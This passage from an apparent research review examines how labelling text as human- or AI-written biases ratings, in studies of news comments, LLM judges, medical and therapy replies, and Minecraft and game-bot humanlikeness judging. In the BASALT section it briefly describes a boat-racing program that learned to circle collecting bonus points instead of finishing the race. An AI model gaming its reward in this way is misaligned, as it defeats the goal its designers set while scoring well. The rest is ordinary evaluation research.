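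The comments came from people who had used AI assistance, so "human with AI assistance" was the only true label in the experiment. It still made raters worse at telling sound comments from flawed ones, narrowing the gap between the two to 0.49, almost as much as the false "human" label did. Participants took the true label to mean a person's ideas polished by an AI, and the reverse label to mean an AI's ideas polished by a person, so the effect seems to have depended on whose ideas they thought they were reading.

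Trust and overall evaluation were also higher under the two labels that put a human first, and highest under plain "human". The two measures had a correlation of 0.89 (1 is perfect), so they reflect little more than one general impression of the commenter. Participants also gave these answers last, so they may have trusted the commenter because they had just found the 32 comments fairly logical. The trust ratings therefore do not show that trust caused the lenient scoring.

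Raters who saw the human label were about as confident when judging fallacious comments as sound ones, with averages of 3.79 and 3.78. Only the unlabelled group was reliably less confident about the fallacious comments, by about a tenth of a point. A researcher could not have used confidence to identify the dependable raters.

Some of the comments probably have no agreed right answer, since even expert annotators often disagree about fallacies in this collection. Such disagreement may shrink the gap in every group, but it cannot explain why the gap differed between groups that had read the same comments. The result also held among the 415 people who correctly remembered their label. It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond short news comments. Half the comments were fallacious, presumably a larger share than most readers see in an ordinary comment section. The effect is large enough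 to justify a second experiment on other material.

### AI models as raters

Author labels can bias the language models that researchers increasingly use in place of human raters. Haverals and Martin gave their Queneau pairs to 13 models as well as to people. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4 percent of the time without labels, 29.8 percent with true labels, and 64.1 percent with swapped labels. The bias was therefore 34.3 percentage points, with a Cohen's h of 0.70. Changing the labels to "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", or describing the machine as "an award-winning AI", gave similar results. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions as well as GPT-4's, and the bias was 25.8 points.

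The models' bias was two and a half times that of the people in the same experiment, and *The human-authorship halo* describes the models as amplifying a human tendency. Whether they do depends on the humans used for comparison, because the Mechanical Turk workers moved by 32 to 37 points on the same measure, about as far as the models did. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from human writing and from the human preferences used in their training. This is plausible, but we can't tell where the bias came from by measuring a difference between labels.

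Nahar and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the news comments. The models' scores for logic showed no statistically reliable difference between any two labels. But each model scored both sound and flawed comments slightly higher under "human" than under "AI", by 0.04 to 0.33 points. The average difference was 0.2, compared with 0.82 for people judging the flawed comments. Like people, the models may have had a bias in favor of the human label, though a weak one.

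The models may have been steadier when judging logic because it is less open to taste than style. The format could matter too. A model that slightly favours human authors can still give a comment nearly the same score whichever author is named, if it scores one comment at a time. When it has to choose between two passages that seem equally good, the same preference could decide the choice almost every time. The large bias over Queneau and the small one over fallacies may therefore be closer in size than they look.

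The models were steadier than people, but they were not better judges in every respect. Without labels, people rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than flawed ones, a slightly larger gap than Gemini's (1.34) and a far larger one than GPT-5.2's (0.80) or Claude's (0.74). Under the "human" label, people's gap was smaller than that of all three models.

### Weaker, absent and reversed effects

For creative writing, the penalty for an AI label has been hard to remove. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans tried to reduce the penalty. They varied the poems and stories and the setting in which people judged them, but the penalty persisted. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the three researchers think people react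 differently to AI in creative writing than in other kinds of work, and they leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI creative writing becomes common.

The subject of a story can weaken the effect. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave readers identical stories, all written by humans, but told some readers that the author was an AI. Readers were less absorbed in stories set in the present day when they saw the AI label. The difference was smaller for science fiction, as the researchers had predicted, according to a later account by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, perhaps because a machine seems a more suitable author for that genre.

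Readers also differ in how they respond to author labels. In the Villanova experiment, people with a favourable view of AI rated stories labelled as AI-made higher than sceptics did. *LLM or Human?* cites work by Li and others in which disclosing AI assistance lowered the average quality rating and spread the ratings out, because some readers became very critical while others did not react at all. The average effect of a label can therefore be far from most readers' reactions. In *Know Your Author*, ratings of short fiction did not reliably change with the label. This may be because fewer of its readers were severe critics, or because enthusiasts' higher ratings offset critics' lower ones.

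Rating a text is also different from being persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) states its finding in its title. This need not contradict the Mechanical Turk results, because those workers judged which paragraph argued better, and nobody measured whether the paragraphs changed their minds. A reader could rate an argument lower because of its author and still be partly persuaded by it.

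For some kinds of advice the effect reverses. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had people make numerical estimates and then revise them after receiving advice. People gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. An estimate has a right answer, and people may reasonably expect a machine to be good with numbers, whereas with health advice they also want someone who cares. But in the fallacy experiment, an AI label did not raise the scores for logic, even though logic would also seem to be a strength of machines. One difference is that people wanted the numerical advice to improve their own answers, while in the fallacy experiment they only had to score news comments.

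Debates are a less certain case of reversal. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had people argue online with either a person or GPT-4. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who believed they were debating a person. Perhaps people concede more easily when they don't think they are losing to another person. But participants were not told who their opponent was, so being persuaded may have shaped their belief, since people might prefer to think they had lost to a machine. In Garcia and colleagues' study of moral justifications, people instead agreed more with reasoning they thought was human. Researchers would have to tell debaters at random that they were facing a person or a machine to find out whether the belief itself makes them concede.

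## Replies to people seeking medical or emotional help

People who write to a doctor about a lump, or to a therapist about their marriage, usually want correct advice and some sign that the person answering cares. Warmth is therefore part of the task, unlike when raters judged the logic of news comments. Warmth is easy to confuse with humanlikeness because we expect people to be warm and machines to be cold, but a human reply, such as a tired doctor's one-line answer, may seem cold to the patient too.

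### Volunteer doctors against ChatGPT

The best-known comparison is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer the public, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three health professionals read each pair of replies, without names and in random order, and had to pick the better one. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6 percent of the 585 comparisons. On five-point scales, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.13 for information quality and 3.65 for empathy, while the doctors' averaged 3.26 and 2.15.

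ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against the doctors' 52. Ayers and colleagues concede that the evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. When the researchers counted only the longer half of the doctors' replies, ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71 percent, and against the longest quarter it fell to 62 percent. But a doctor's reply needed only about 62 words to be in that quarter, whereas three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168, so even this check mostly compared short replies with long ones. Matching replies properly on length might have narrowed the gap further, though some of the longer replies may have won because they were more informative.

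Warmth seems to have mattered a good deal in some choices. One person had run head first into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The evaluators scored the doctor's bare list of warning signs slightly higher for quality than ChatGPT's reply (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high for empathy. On a question about a lingering cough, two of the three evaluators preferred the doctor's reply, which suggested possible mild asthma and an inhaler, even though ChatGPT's scored slightly higher for both quality and empathy.

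The evaluators were all coauthors of the paper and knew that every pair contained a chatbot's reply. Nobody asked them to guess which one it was, but they could probably tell. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), which compared doctors with ChatGPT on questions about medicines, evaluators at three levels of experience recognised ChatGPT's replies in 209 of 210 cases, even though the doctors' and ChatGPT's replies differed less in length than in this study. If the coauthors did recognise ChatGPT, they clearly didn't mark its replies down for that, and they may have hoped it would do well.

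Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, addressed this objection by showing 1,454 members of the public replies to 65 of the same questions. Each person read one reply and imagined being the patient. ChatGPT's replies again scored higher for both empathy and quality. Eleven student assistants, who didn't know AI was involved, also assessed the replies' content. They rated how rushed the replies seemed on a three-point scale, and the doctors' replies averaged 2.42 while ChatGPT's averaged 1.11. ChatGPT's replies more often acknowledged the patient's feelings and referred to details of the question, and they contained no more jargon than the doctors' did.

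The doctors, however, were answering strangers anonymously and without pay. Ruben and colleagues warn that these replies probably don't represent how doctors write to their own patients. The same caution applies to *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), which tested newer models against doctors on Reddit. Assessors broadly approved of more than 90 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies in nine of ten categories. GPT-5 reached that level in only seven, missing it in empathy and two others, so newer models are not all equally warm. Assessors disapproved of at least 45 percent of the doctors' replies in nine categories.

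### Therapists who knew they were competing

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) gave the human side a better chance. Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, wrote replies to invented scenes from couple therapy, knowing they would compete with ChatGPT. The experts voted for the best of one another's replies, and the researchers picked the best of several from GPT-4. The researchers had told GPT-4 to aim for therapeutic qualities close to those the raters would score.

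For each of 18 scenes, 830 people read one reply, written by either a therapist or ChatGPT. They rated it on five statements, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, and then guessed who had written it. They correctly identified 56.1 percent of the therapists' replies and 51.2 percent of ChatGPT's, a d' of only about 0.18. Accuracy varied between scenes, from about 41 to 69 percent. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 5 to 35.

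| | Believed a therapist wrote it | Believed ChatGPT wrote it | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 30.0 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| Therapists' replies | 28.8 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| All replies | 29.5 | 23.8 | |

ChatGPT's replies scored 1.6 points higher than those written by humans, about a twentieth of the scale's range, regardless of who readers believed had written them. Replies that readers believed were human scored 5.7 points higher than those they believed were AI. Readers of the imitated poets had also preferred the AI's writing while favouring whatever they believed a human had written.

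Hatch and colleagues suspect "technophobia", but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. Readers also rated each reply before guessing who wrote it, so the rating may have shaped the guess. Length is a problem again, because ChatGPT wrote nearly twice as much as the therapists. The researchers also had software score the replies for empathy, and ChatGPT's lead on that measure was no longer reliable once they allowed for length and the mix of parts of speech. With only 36 replies, though, that analysis couldn't rule out a real difference.

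Clinical training did not help readers recognise the AI in a Swedish study. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, gave 43 psychologists and psychotherapists answers from a newspaper's mental health column and GPT-4's answers to the same letters. The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance. The columnists had a median of 834 words to work with, so their replies were not hastily written, and the researchers had removed giveaways such as bullet points from GPT-4's text.

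GPT-4's unlabeled answers averaged slightly higher on all four five-point scales. The lead was reliable for sharing the letter writer's feelings (3.45 against 3.05) and for wanting to help (3.66 against 3.27), but not for understanding those feelings or for scientific quality. The clinicians read only six letters between them, and one columnist had written most of the expert answers. The researchers stopped recruiting well short of the 64 clinicians they had planned, so they could have missed small differences.

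Ratings differed much more according to who the clinicians thought had written the answer. Answers they thought an expert had written scored 0.8 points higher for scientific quality and 1.7 points higher for empathy than those they thought a machine had written. Either they assumed a machine could not feel and scored its answers lower, or they guessed that answers lacking empathy came from a machine.

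### Labels on letters of support and medical advice

Experiments with random labels can distinguish these two explanations. At the University of Southern California (USC), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a complicated situation in their own lives. Each person later received a reply from another participant or from Microsoft's Bing Chat, labeled correctly or incorrectly as human or AI. *Artificial intelligence can help people feel heard* (USC, 2024) reports that the chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, while the AI label made them feel less heard. The researchers matched the AI replies to the typical length of the human ones, so length cannot explain the chatbot's advantage. But the human replies came from untrained volunteers, not therapists.

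Ruben and colleagues also labelled their replies at random as written by a doctor or a chatbot. The table compares the two experiments, and both columns give differences in points. The USC figures come from the lecture notes *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, which reanalyse the researchers' published data on 455 people.

| Experiment and question | AI text minus human text | Human label minus AI label |
|---|---|---|
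| USC (1–7): feeling heard | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| USC (1–7): connection to the responder | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| USC (1–7): reply captured what I said | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ruben and colleagues (1–5): empathy | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ruben and colleagues (1–5): quality of information | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ruben and colleagues (1–5): trust | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On every question, AI-written replies scored higher than human-written ones, and replies labelled as human scored higher than those labelled as AI, so AI text labelled as human scored highest. In the USC experiment, the two effects on feeling heard were about equal (the label effect was about half a standard deviation), so an honestly labelled chatbot did about as well as an honestly labelled person. In the comparison with forum doctors, the text mattered far more than the label, probably because the doctors' replies were easy to beat.

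In both experiments, the label affected judgments of the content less than judgments of the relationship. The difference was clearest on the USC question about whether the reply had captured what the person said, where the label had a third of the effect it had on connection. People could check the reply against their own story, so they had less need to rely on the author's identity.

One weakness in Ruben's experiment is that the researchers kept only people who remembered the stated author and passed other checks. This left 978 people who had read the "doctor" label and 476 who had read the "chatbot" label. If the groups began at equal size, the researchers excluded far more people from the chatbot group, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive to AI authorship.

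Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that labels saying who wrote medical advice affected judgments of its reliability as much as judgments of its empathy. They ran two experiments, one with 1,050 people of many nationalities and one with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read the same four exchanges, on subjects such as colonoscopy and giving up smoking. A third were told that a doctor had written the advice, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together. Only the last label was true, because ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a doctor had corrected it. None of the advice was purely human, so the experiments cannot show whether AI advice is better when readers don't know the source.

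In the first experiment, advice labelled as a doctor's scored higher than advice labelled as an AI's for empathy (Cohen's d of 0.27) and reliability (0.28). Cohen's d is the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and 0.2 again counts as small. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't just marking down everything labelled as AI. Advice labelled as coming from a doctor working with an AI scored no better than advice labelled as an AI's alone. With the news comments, by contrast, raters were almost as lenient towards "human with AI assistance" as towards "human".

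In the second experiment, people also said they were less willing to follow the advice if it was labelled as involving an AI (d ≥ 0.31). But when they were offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, nearly the same share saved it after reading the AI label (18.5 percent) as after reading the doctor label (19.3 percent). Saving a link may show only curiosity, but it was the only behaviour measured.

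Matan Rubin and colleagues looked more closely at which kind of empathy the label affects. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes their nine studies, published in 2025, of more than 6,000 people. Participants shared an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply, which half of them believed came from another participant. They generally found the reply less empathic if they thought it came from an AI. Ratings were almost the same under both labels when the reply mainly showed understanding, but the human label raised ratings for replies that expressed shared feeling or concern. Like the medical advice experiments, these studies did not compare AI text with human text.

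Labeling text as AI-written doesn't always remove its advantage with raters. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), people reading replies to someone else's troubles rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than the humans', even when they knew the source and even when the humans were trained crisis responders. Because the readers were not the ones in trouble, they may have found it easier to judge the wording alone.

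### Warm replies, correct replies and later results

A kind answer can be wrong, but Ayers and colleagues counted accuracy only as part of quality and did not have it rated separately. According to *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026), Kim and others compared ChatGPT with sleep specialists and found that lay readers thought ChatGPT was more empathic and more helpful. Professionals agreed that it was more empathic but thought the specialists were more helpful. Lay readers may have been less able than professionals to notice what ChatGPT's answers lacked, or they may have wanted different things from the answers.

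AI can also do better on accuracy. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026), chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery scored higher than experts' for accuracy and completeness, and fewer of them were misleading or potentially harmful. The researchers had chosen general questions that they expected chatbots to get right.

In the study of questions about medicines, evaluators recognised almost every ChatGPT reply and favoured the doctors' replies. They may have noticed real mistakes in ChatGPT's replies, or marked them down because they recognised the source. Two investigators searched the replies for errors, but their work doesn't show whether ChatGPT or the doctors made more. One read only the doctors' replies, the other read only ChatGPT's, and they published only a selection of the most serious errors.

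The USC experiment had a better test of task success, at least for understanding. People first rated how strongly they felt six emotions, including fear and anger. Bing Chat and the human responders then estimated those ratings from each person's account, and Bing Chat's estimates were closer. This test doesn't rely on anyone judging whether a reply seemed empathic, and its result agrees with the higher ratings for the chatbot's text.

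Recipients of the chatbot's replies also reported more hope and less distress. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people disclosed their feelings to a partner for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally whether they believed the partner was a person or an AI. So this belief may affect how people rate a reply more than how they feel after a conversation.

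Evidence about symptoms is more limited. Franke Föyen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies that found weak evidence of improvement in depression, stress and phobias after AI-based treatment, with a serious risk of bias. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (2025) reports results comparable to care delivered by people, but the programme it studied includes human support, so the results can't be attributed to the AI alone. It is also unclear whether the replies that raters find warmest help patients most. A therapist sometimes has to tell a client something unwelcome, and a stranger scoring that reply alone for empathy might well mark it down.

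### Does sympathy need someone who feels it?

As with the letter of condolence, whether the lower ratings for an AI's sympathy are a bias depends on what raters are judging. Who wrote a reply doesn't matter to whether it recognised that its reader felt humiliated, but it matters more than the wording when the question is whether anybody cared. Ayers's scale for "empathy or bedside manner" could be read either way. Rubin's participants seem to have distinguished between the two questions, since the label hardly affected their ratings of understanding.

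The psychologist Anat Perry, a coauthor of Rubin's, offers one defence of the lower ratings. According to a blog post, *why your brain doesnt trust robot hugs* (2026), Perry argues that we learn from another person's empathy where we stand in that person's life. A friend who stays up late to answer a message has shown some willingness to make an effort for us, and may do so again, whereas a chatbot would have answered anyone. On this view, people who rate an AI's sympathy lower have noticed that it lacks this information.

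The argument is strong for friends but weaker for these experiments, in which the human was usually an anonymous stranger the participant would never meet. But some people in Rubin's studies chose to wait for a human to read their story even though they would get no reply. They had no wording to misjudge, so they must have valued the attention itself. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports a similar preference in its title. The preference and the ratings are compatible, because people can think one reply is better written and still want to hear from the other writer.

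*Tool or Companion?* (2026) describes the position that an AI's empathy cannot be genuine, however authentic it appears, because it comes from learned language patterns, not emotion. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024), a reply to an article by Perry, objects to making the value of empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. It argues that a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it genuine, and that therapy can be valuable for someone who distrusts psychologists. These examples show that recipients can be wrong about what helps them. But the parent does feel something, so that example can't show that empathy without feeling is worth as much.

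*The algorithmic patient* (2026) argues against judging AI therapy only by whether it reproduces the outputs of human therapy, such as fewer symptoms or satisfied clients, which it calls the "Turing Trap". On many accounts of therapy, the relationship is itself the treatment. Someone with severe depression might reasonably answer that they came for relief from their symptoms. The article also notes that some people find it easier to tell a machine about their health because it won't judge them. These people also care whether a human or a machine is replying, but they prefer the machine.

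The lower reliability scores need a different justification, because advice about a colonoscopy is equally sound whoever wrote it. Most readers can't check such advice, so a doctor's licence is a fair reason to trust it. But in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, people didn't trust the AI's advice more when they read that a doctor had revised it, as they should have if credentials were the whole explanation. The lower scores therefore look more like a bias.

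A clinic that wanted the highest ratings could send AI-written replies under a doctor's name. Ruben and colleagues consider it an ethical duty to tell patients about the AI, although their results suggest that disclosure would lower the ratings. The advice would be no worse without disclosure, but patients might have valued the kind words only as a sign that the doctor had thought about them.

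## Minecraft players: judges asked who did better and who seemed human

In an unusual set of data from the building game Minecraft, the same judges said which of two players did better at tasks such as finding a cave, and which seemed more human. A patient may reasonably care whether a person wrote the kind words in a reply, but a player has either found a cave or not, whether that player is a human or an AI.

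The data come from MineRL BASALT, a competition held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Game-playing programs usually learn from a reward, a score calculated by code, and a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong thing. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for a boat-racing game that learned to circle forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The organisers therefore chose tasks that people understand at once but that are hard to score with code. They gave teams a plain-English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, and human judges scored the results.

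The first of the four tasks was to find a cave within three minutes without digging down to one. The second was to build a beautiful waterfall on a mountainside and photograph it. Minecraft has no camera, so the player's view when the video ended counted as the photograph. The third was to fence in two animals of the same kind beside a village house. The fourth was to build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and then give a short tour of it.

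### The 2022 form and its last question

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2022 results, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the public dataset of judgments. Sixty-five paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk made 3,049 comparisons, not counting 417 poor answers that the organisers threw out. Workers had to pass a short quiz on Minecraft to qualify. For each comparison, they watched two videos of players who had started from the same spot in the same world.

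The 17 players were 13 teams' programs, a baseline program that imitated the human recordings, a program that acted at random, and two human experts. Both experts were researchers on the study, so they presumably knew what the judges would be looking for. Nobody told the judges which players were human, but the instructions said that their answers would rank the entries in a competition, and the form mentioned bots. These judges therefore had more reason to suspect they were judging a program than someone reading a poem would.

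Judges of the waterfall task first answered whether each player had made a waterfall and ended the video looking at it. They then said who had moved more efficiently, who had chosen the better location and who had taken the better picture. The next question was "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?" Immediately below it, judges had to say which player was better overall, or call it a draw, and give a reason of at least 100 characters. The humanlikeness question was also the last of the specific questions on the house form and in the list of questions for the other two tasks.

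The position matters because judges had just thought about who seemed like a bot when they reached the overall verdict. The instructions could have strengthened the effect by introducing the specific questions as ones that "may help you decide which of the two players completes the task better". A judge who marked a player down for seeming like a bot could fairly claim to be following the instructions, although seeming human was not part of any task description. Since all the questions were on one page, judges could also have picked a winner first and then answered the other questions to match.

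### Better and more human at once

The organisers turned the overall verdicts into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. After each comparison, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was surprising, while a draw pulls the two estimates together. Draws made up 28 percent of comparisons for caves, 31 percent for waterfalls, and 44 percent each for pens and houses. In the table, 0 is the average of all players on a task and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above it.

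| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp (first prize) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (second prize) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Behaviour cloning (imitation baseline) | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

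GoUp, the best program, was partly scripted. Its makers trained it to recognize caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote code for much of what it did next. For the house, it used fixed routines to build pillars, walls and doors. It made waterfalls at nearly the human rate but trailed the experts on all the other criteria for that task, including the location, the picture and seeming human. A judge comparing GoUp with an expert would often have seen two finished waterfalls and preferred the expert's. The expert's better location and picture could explain that preference, but so could a dislike of GoUp's mechanical play.

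The judges' written reasons sometimes mention both how well a player did the task and how the player behaved. After watching two attempts at building an animal pen, one judge wrote that the left player had met all the requirements, while the right one "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The left player had already done better on the task, so the bot remark may not have affected the judgment. Another judge, comparing two searches for a cave, complained that a player "went AFK", gamers' slang for being away from the keyboard. People do this, so a player who stands still doesn't necessarily look like a machine.

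In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues average the answers to each question for six of the players, and no program beat the human experts on any question. The experts were therefore rated both better and more humanlike. They would have come first whether judges cared only about the waterfall or only about which player seemed human, so the averages don't show which of the two the judges rewarded.

### An analysis that the data would allow

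A researcher with the individual answers, not just the totals, could look only at pairs in which both players had the same answers to the factual questions, such as two players who both made a waterfall and ended by looking at it. If the player who seemed more human still won most of these comparisons, task success as the factual questions measure it could not be the reason.

The animal pen suits this best because its form had six factual questions, such as whether the pen had a gate and whether the animals could escape. The waterfall form had two, and the house form had only one, about harm to the village, so two players could tie on it even if one had built a much better house.

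The remaining comparative questions can go into an equation, here for the chance that the left player wins overall:

log odds(left wins) = b × H + c₁ × Q₁ + c₂ × Q₂ + …

H is 1 if the judge found the left player more humanlike, −1 if the right, and 0 for a draw. Each Q codes the answer to another question in the same way, such as who chose the better location. The weight b measures how strongly seeming human goes with winning when the judge's other answers are the same. Overall draws need either a slightly larger model or a second run without them. Fitting the equation to pairs of programs alone would also be worthwhile, because b could not then simply reflect some unlisted skill that the two human experts had.

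A large b would still have two possible explanations. Judges may reward players for seeming human, or they may tick "more human-like" along with everything else for a player they already like, much as people credited their favourite pictures to a human artist. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to rerun the comparisons, leaving the humanlikeness question off the form for a random half of the judges. That would at least show whether asking the question changes the overall verdict.

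*BEDD* suggests using the detailed questions to find which factors most influence the overall verdict. No published study appears to have compared the tied pairs, though the answers and videos have been free to download since 2023.

### A smaller test that put the overall verdict first

The year before, the organisers had given a separate prize for the most humanlike program, for which judges compared videos on humanlikeness alone. The overall winner, a team called KAIROS, won that prize too. Its overall lead came almost entirely from the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81, compared with between −0.23 and 0.15 on the other tasks.

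The KAIROS team then ran its own comparison, with seven evaluators and 268 pairs of videos. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, asked which player had best completed the task, which was fastest and which behaved more like a human, in that order. Evaluators could answer "None", which counted as a draw. The players were people, the team's prize-winning hybrid of learned and scripted parts, a version that explored by script instead of learned navigation, and a program that only imitated people. The TrueSkill ratings in the table are unadjusted, so they aren't comparable with those from 2022. Their standard deviations range from 1.2 to 2.1.

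| Player | Cave: best | Cave: humanlike | Waterfall: best | Waterfall: humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 32.9 | 39.0 | 24.4 | 26.5 |
| Hybrid | 25.1 | 28.3 | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| Scripted exploration | 24.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 24.5 |
| Imitation | 24.3 | 21.5 | 15.2 | 21.3 |

In the cave task, the scripted and imitating programs tied on performance, but the scripted program scored five points higher on humanlikeness. Evaluators evidently didn't just give the same answer twice, and seeming more human did not earn the scripted program a better overall rating. This is limited evidence, though, because each pairing had only about 11 comparisons if the 268 were spread evenly over four tasks and six possible pairings. When these two programs were compared directly, evaluators also answered "None" to the first question 44 percent of the time. Perhaps neither program had found a cave, in which case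 humanlikeness would have had no chance to affect the answer.

In direct comparisons on the waterfall task, evaluators judged the hybrid better than a human 70 percent of the time, faster 90 percent of the time, and more humanlike 60 percent of the time. Goecks and colleagues explain that the people in the recordings were not always able or willing to do the task as described. An evaluator who watches somebody wander over a mountain and never pour any water may well mistake that person for a broken program. Here success may have made a player seem human, which is the reverse of judges rewarding humanlikeness. With about 11 votes, however, 60 percent can't be distinguished from an even split.

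### Equal skill, different impressions

Humanlikeness is easier to separate from success when players succeed equally but behave differently. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built such players for a commercial combat game. Three programs learned to run to a target, and by the end of training each took about 12 seconds on average. The researchers had seen the two older programs swing the camera wildly, bump into walls and sometimes move too slowly, so they trained the third with penalties for these problems and let it turn in finer steps.

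Each judge watched six pairs of videos, one of a person and one of a program, and had to choose the one that moved more like a human. The median judge picked the person in five of six pairs against either of the older programs, but in only three of six against the new one. Milani and colleagues count the new program as having passed because the 95 percent confidence interval for the median included 50 percent. The interval ran from 50 to 50, which overstates its precision, because a judge's score on six pairs can only move in steps of about 17 points. The median could therefore stay at 50 even if the average were somewhat higher. Still, the 92 judges who saw the new program were, as a group, far less accurate than those who saw the older ones.

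A program can thus seem much more human without reaching its target any sooner. But nobody asked these judges which player was better. The obvious next step would be to show judges an old and a new program together and ask only which is better. Their answers would still need careful interpretation, because a judge may consider running into walls bad navigation whether a human or a program does it.

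When judges explained their choices, they mentioned smooth movement more than anything else, but they disagreed about what it meant. Less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move perfectly. One judge mistook a real person for a machine because the player took the longest possible route, and the judge thought a human would take the easiest. Another took bumping into a wall as a sign of a human, because people do that when they look away for a moment. Judges' experience with games did not predict their accuracy.

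"Humanlike" had two meanings. The question was about movement in the real world, but of the 53 explanations the researchers checked, 11 were clearly about how a person controls a game character, only 2 were clearly about how a person walks, and 40 could have been about either. The BASALT form avoided this problem by contrasting "human-like" with a bot, but didn't specify which kind of human. Clumsy beginners and experts are both human, but a judge who pictures an expert will almost by definition find the better player more humanlike.

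### Bots that beat the human average

The BotPrize went to the bot that seemed most human, regardless of how well it played. Programs and people fought one another in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004, and each carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. In 2012 two bots shared the prize with humanness ratings of 52 percent, while the human players averaged 40 percent, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012). One of the winning bots, *MirrorBot*, copied the behaviour of the players it met.

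People had also been mistaken for machines in the Loebner chat contests, but these human players were trying to win the fight, not to convince anyone they were human. There were only four of them, and two scored above 50 percent. The best scored 53.3 percent, slightly ahead of both winning bots. By New Atlas's figures, the humans averaged 41.4 percent and all the bots averaged 34.2.

If these averages are treated as H and F, d' is about 0.19 and c about +0.31. The judges could barely tell people from bots, and they tended to answer "bot". This bias lowered everyone's rating and mostly explains why the human average was below 50 percent. The two winners' results are harder to explain, because they beat the human average despite the same bias. However, the judges were playing while they judged. *Navigates Like Me* cites earlier research in which tagging became part of the game, and some players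 cared more about the fight than about judging well.

### Newer agents in games and on computers

Most studies of humanlike players still test only whether they seem human. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) describes some version of the Turing test as the usual method. Programs have come close to people on such tests in several settings. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), participants judged a simulated character's behaviour more humanlike than real human behaviour 43 percent of the time in one evaluation and 46 percent in the other, where 50 percent would be parity.

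*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reports that its best program often convinced evaluators who watched short videos. A follow-up on simulated hand movements, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), found that its 22 evaluators were close to chance on one task, turning an object in the hand. But the researchers ranked 25 recordings of each program by success and humanlikeness together, and drew the clips from the top five. The evaluators therefore saw the programs at their most successful and most humanlike, so we can't use their judgments to find out how the two are related.

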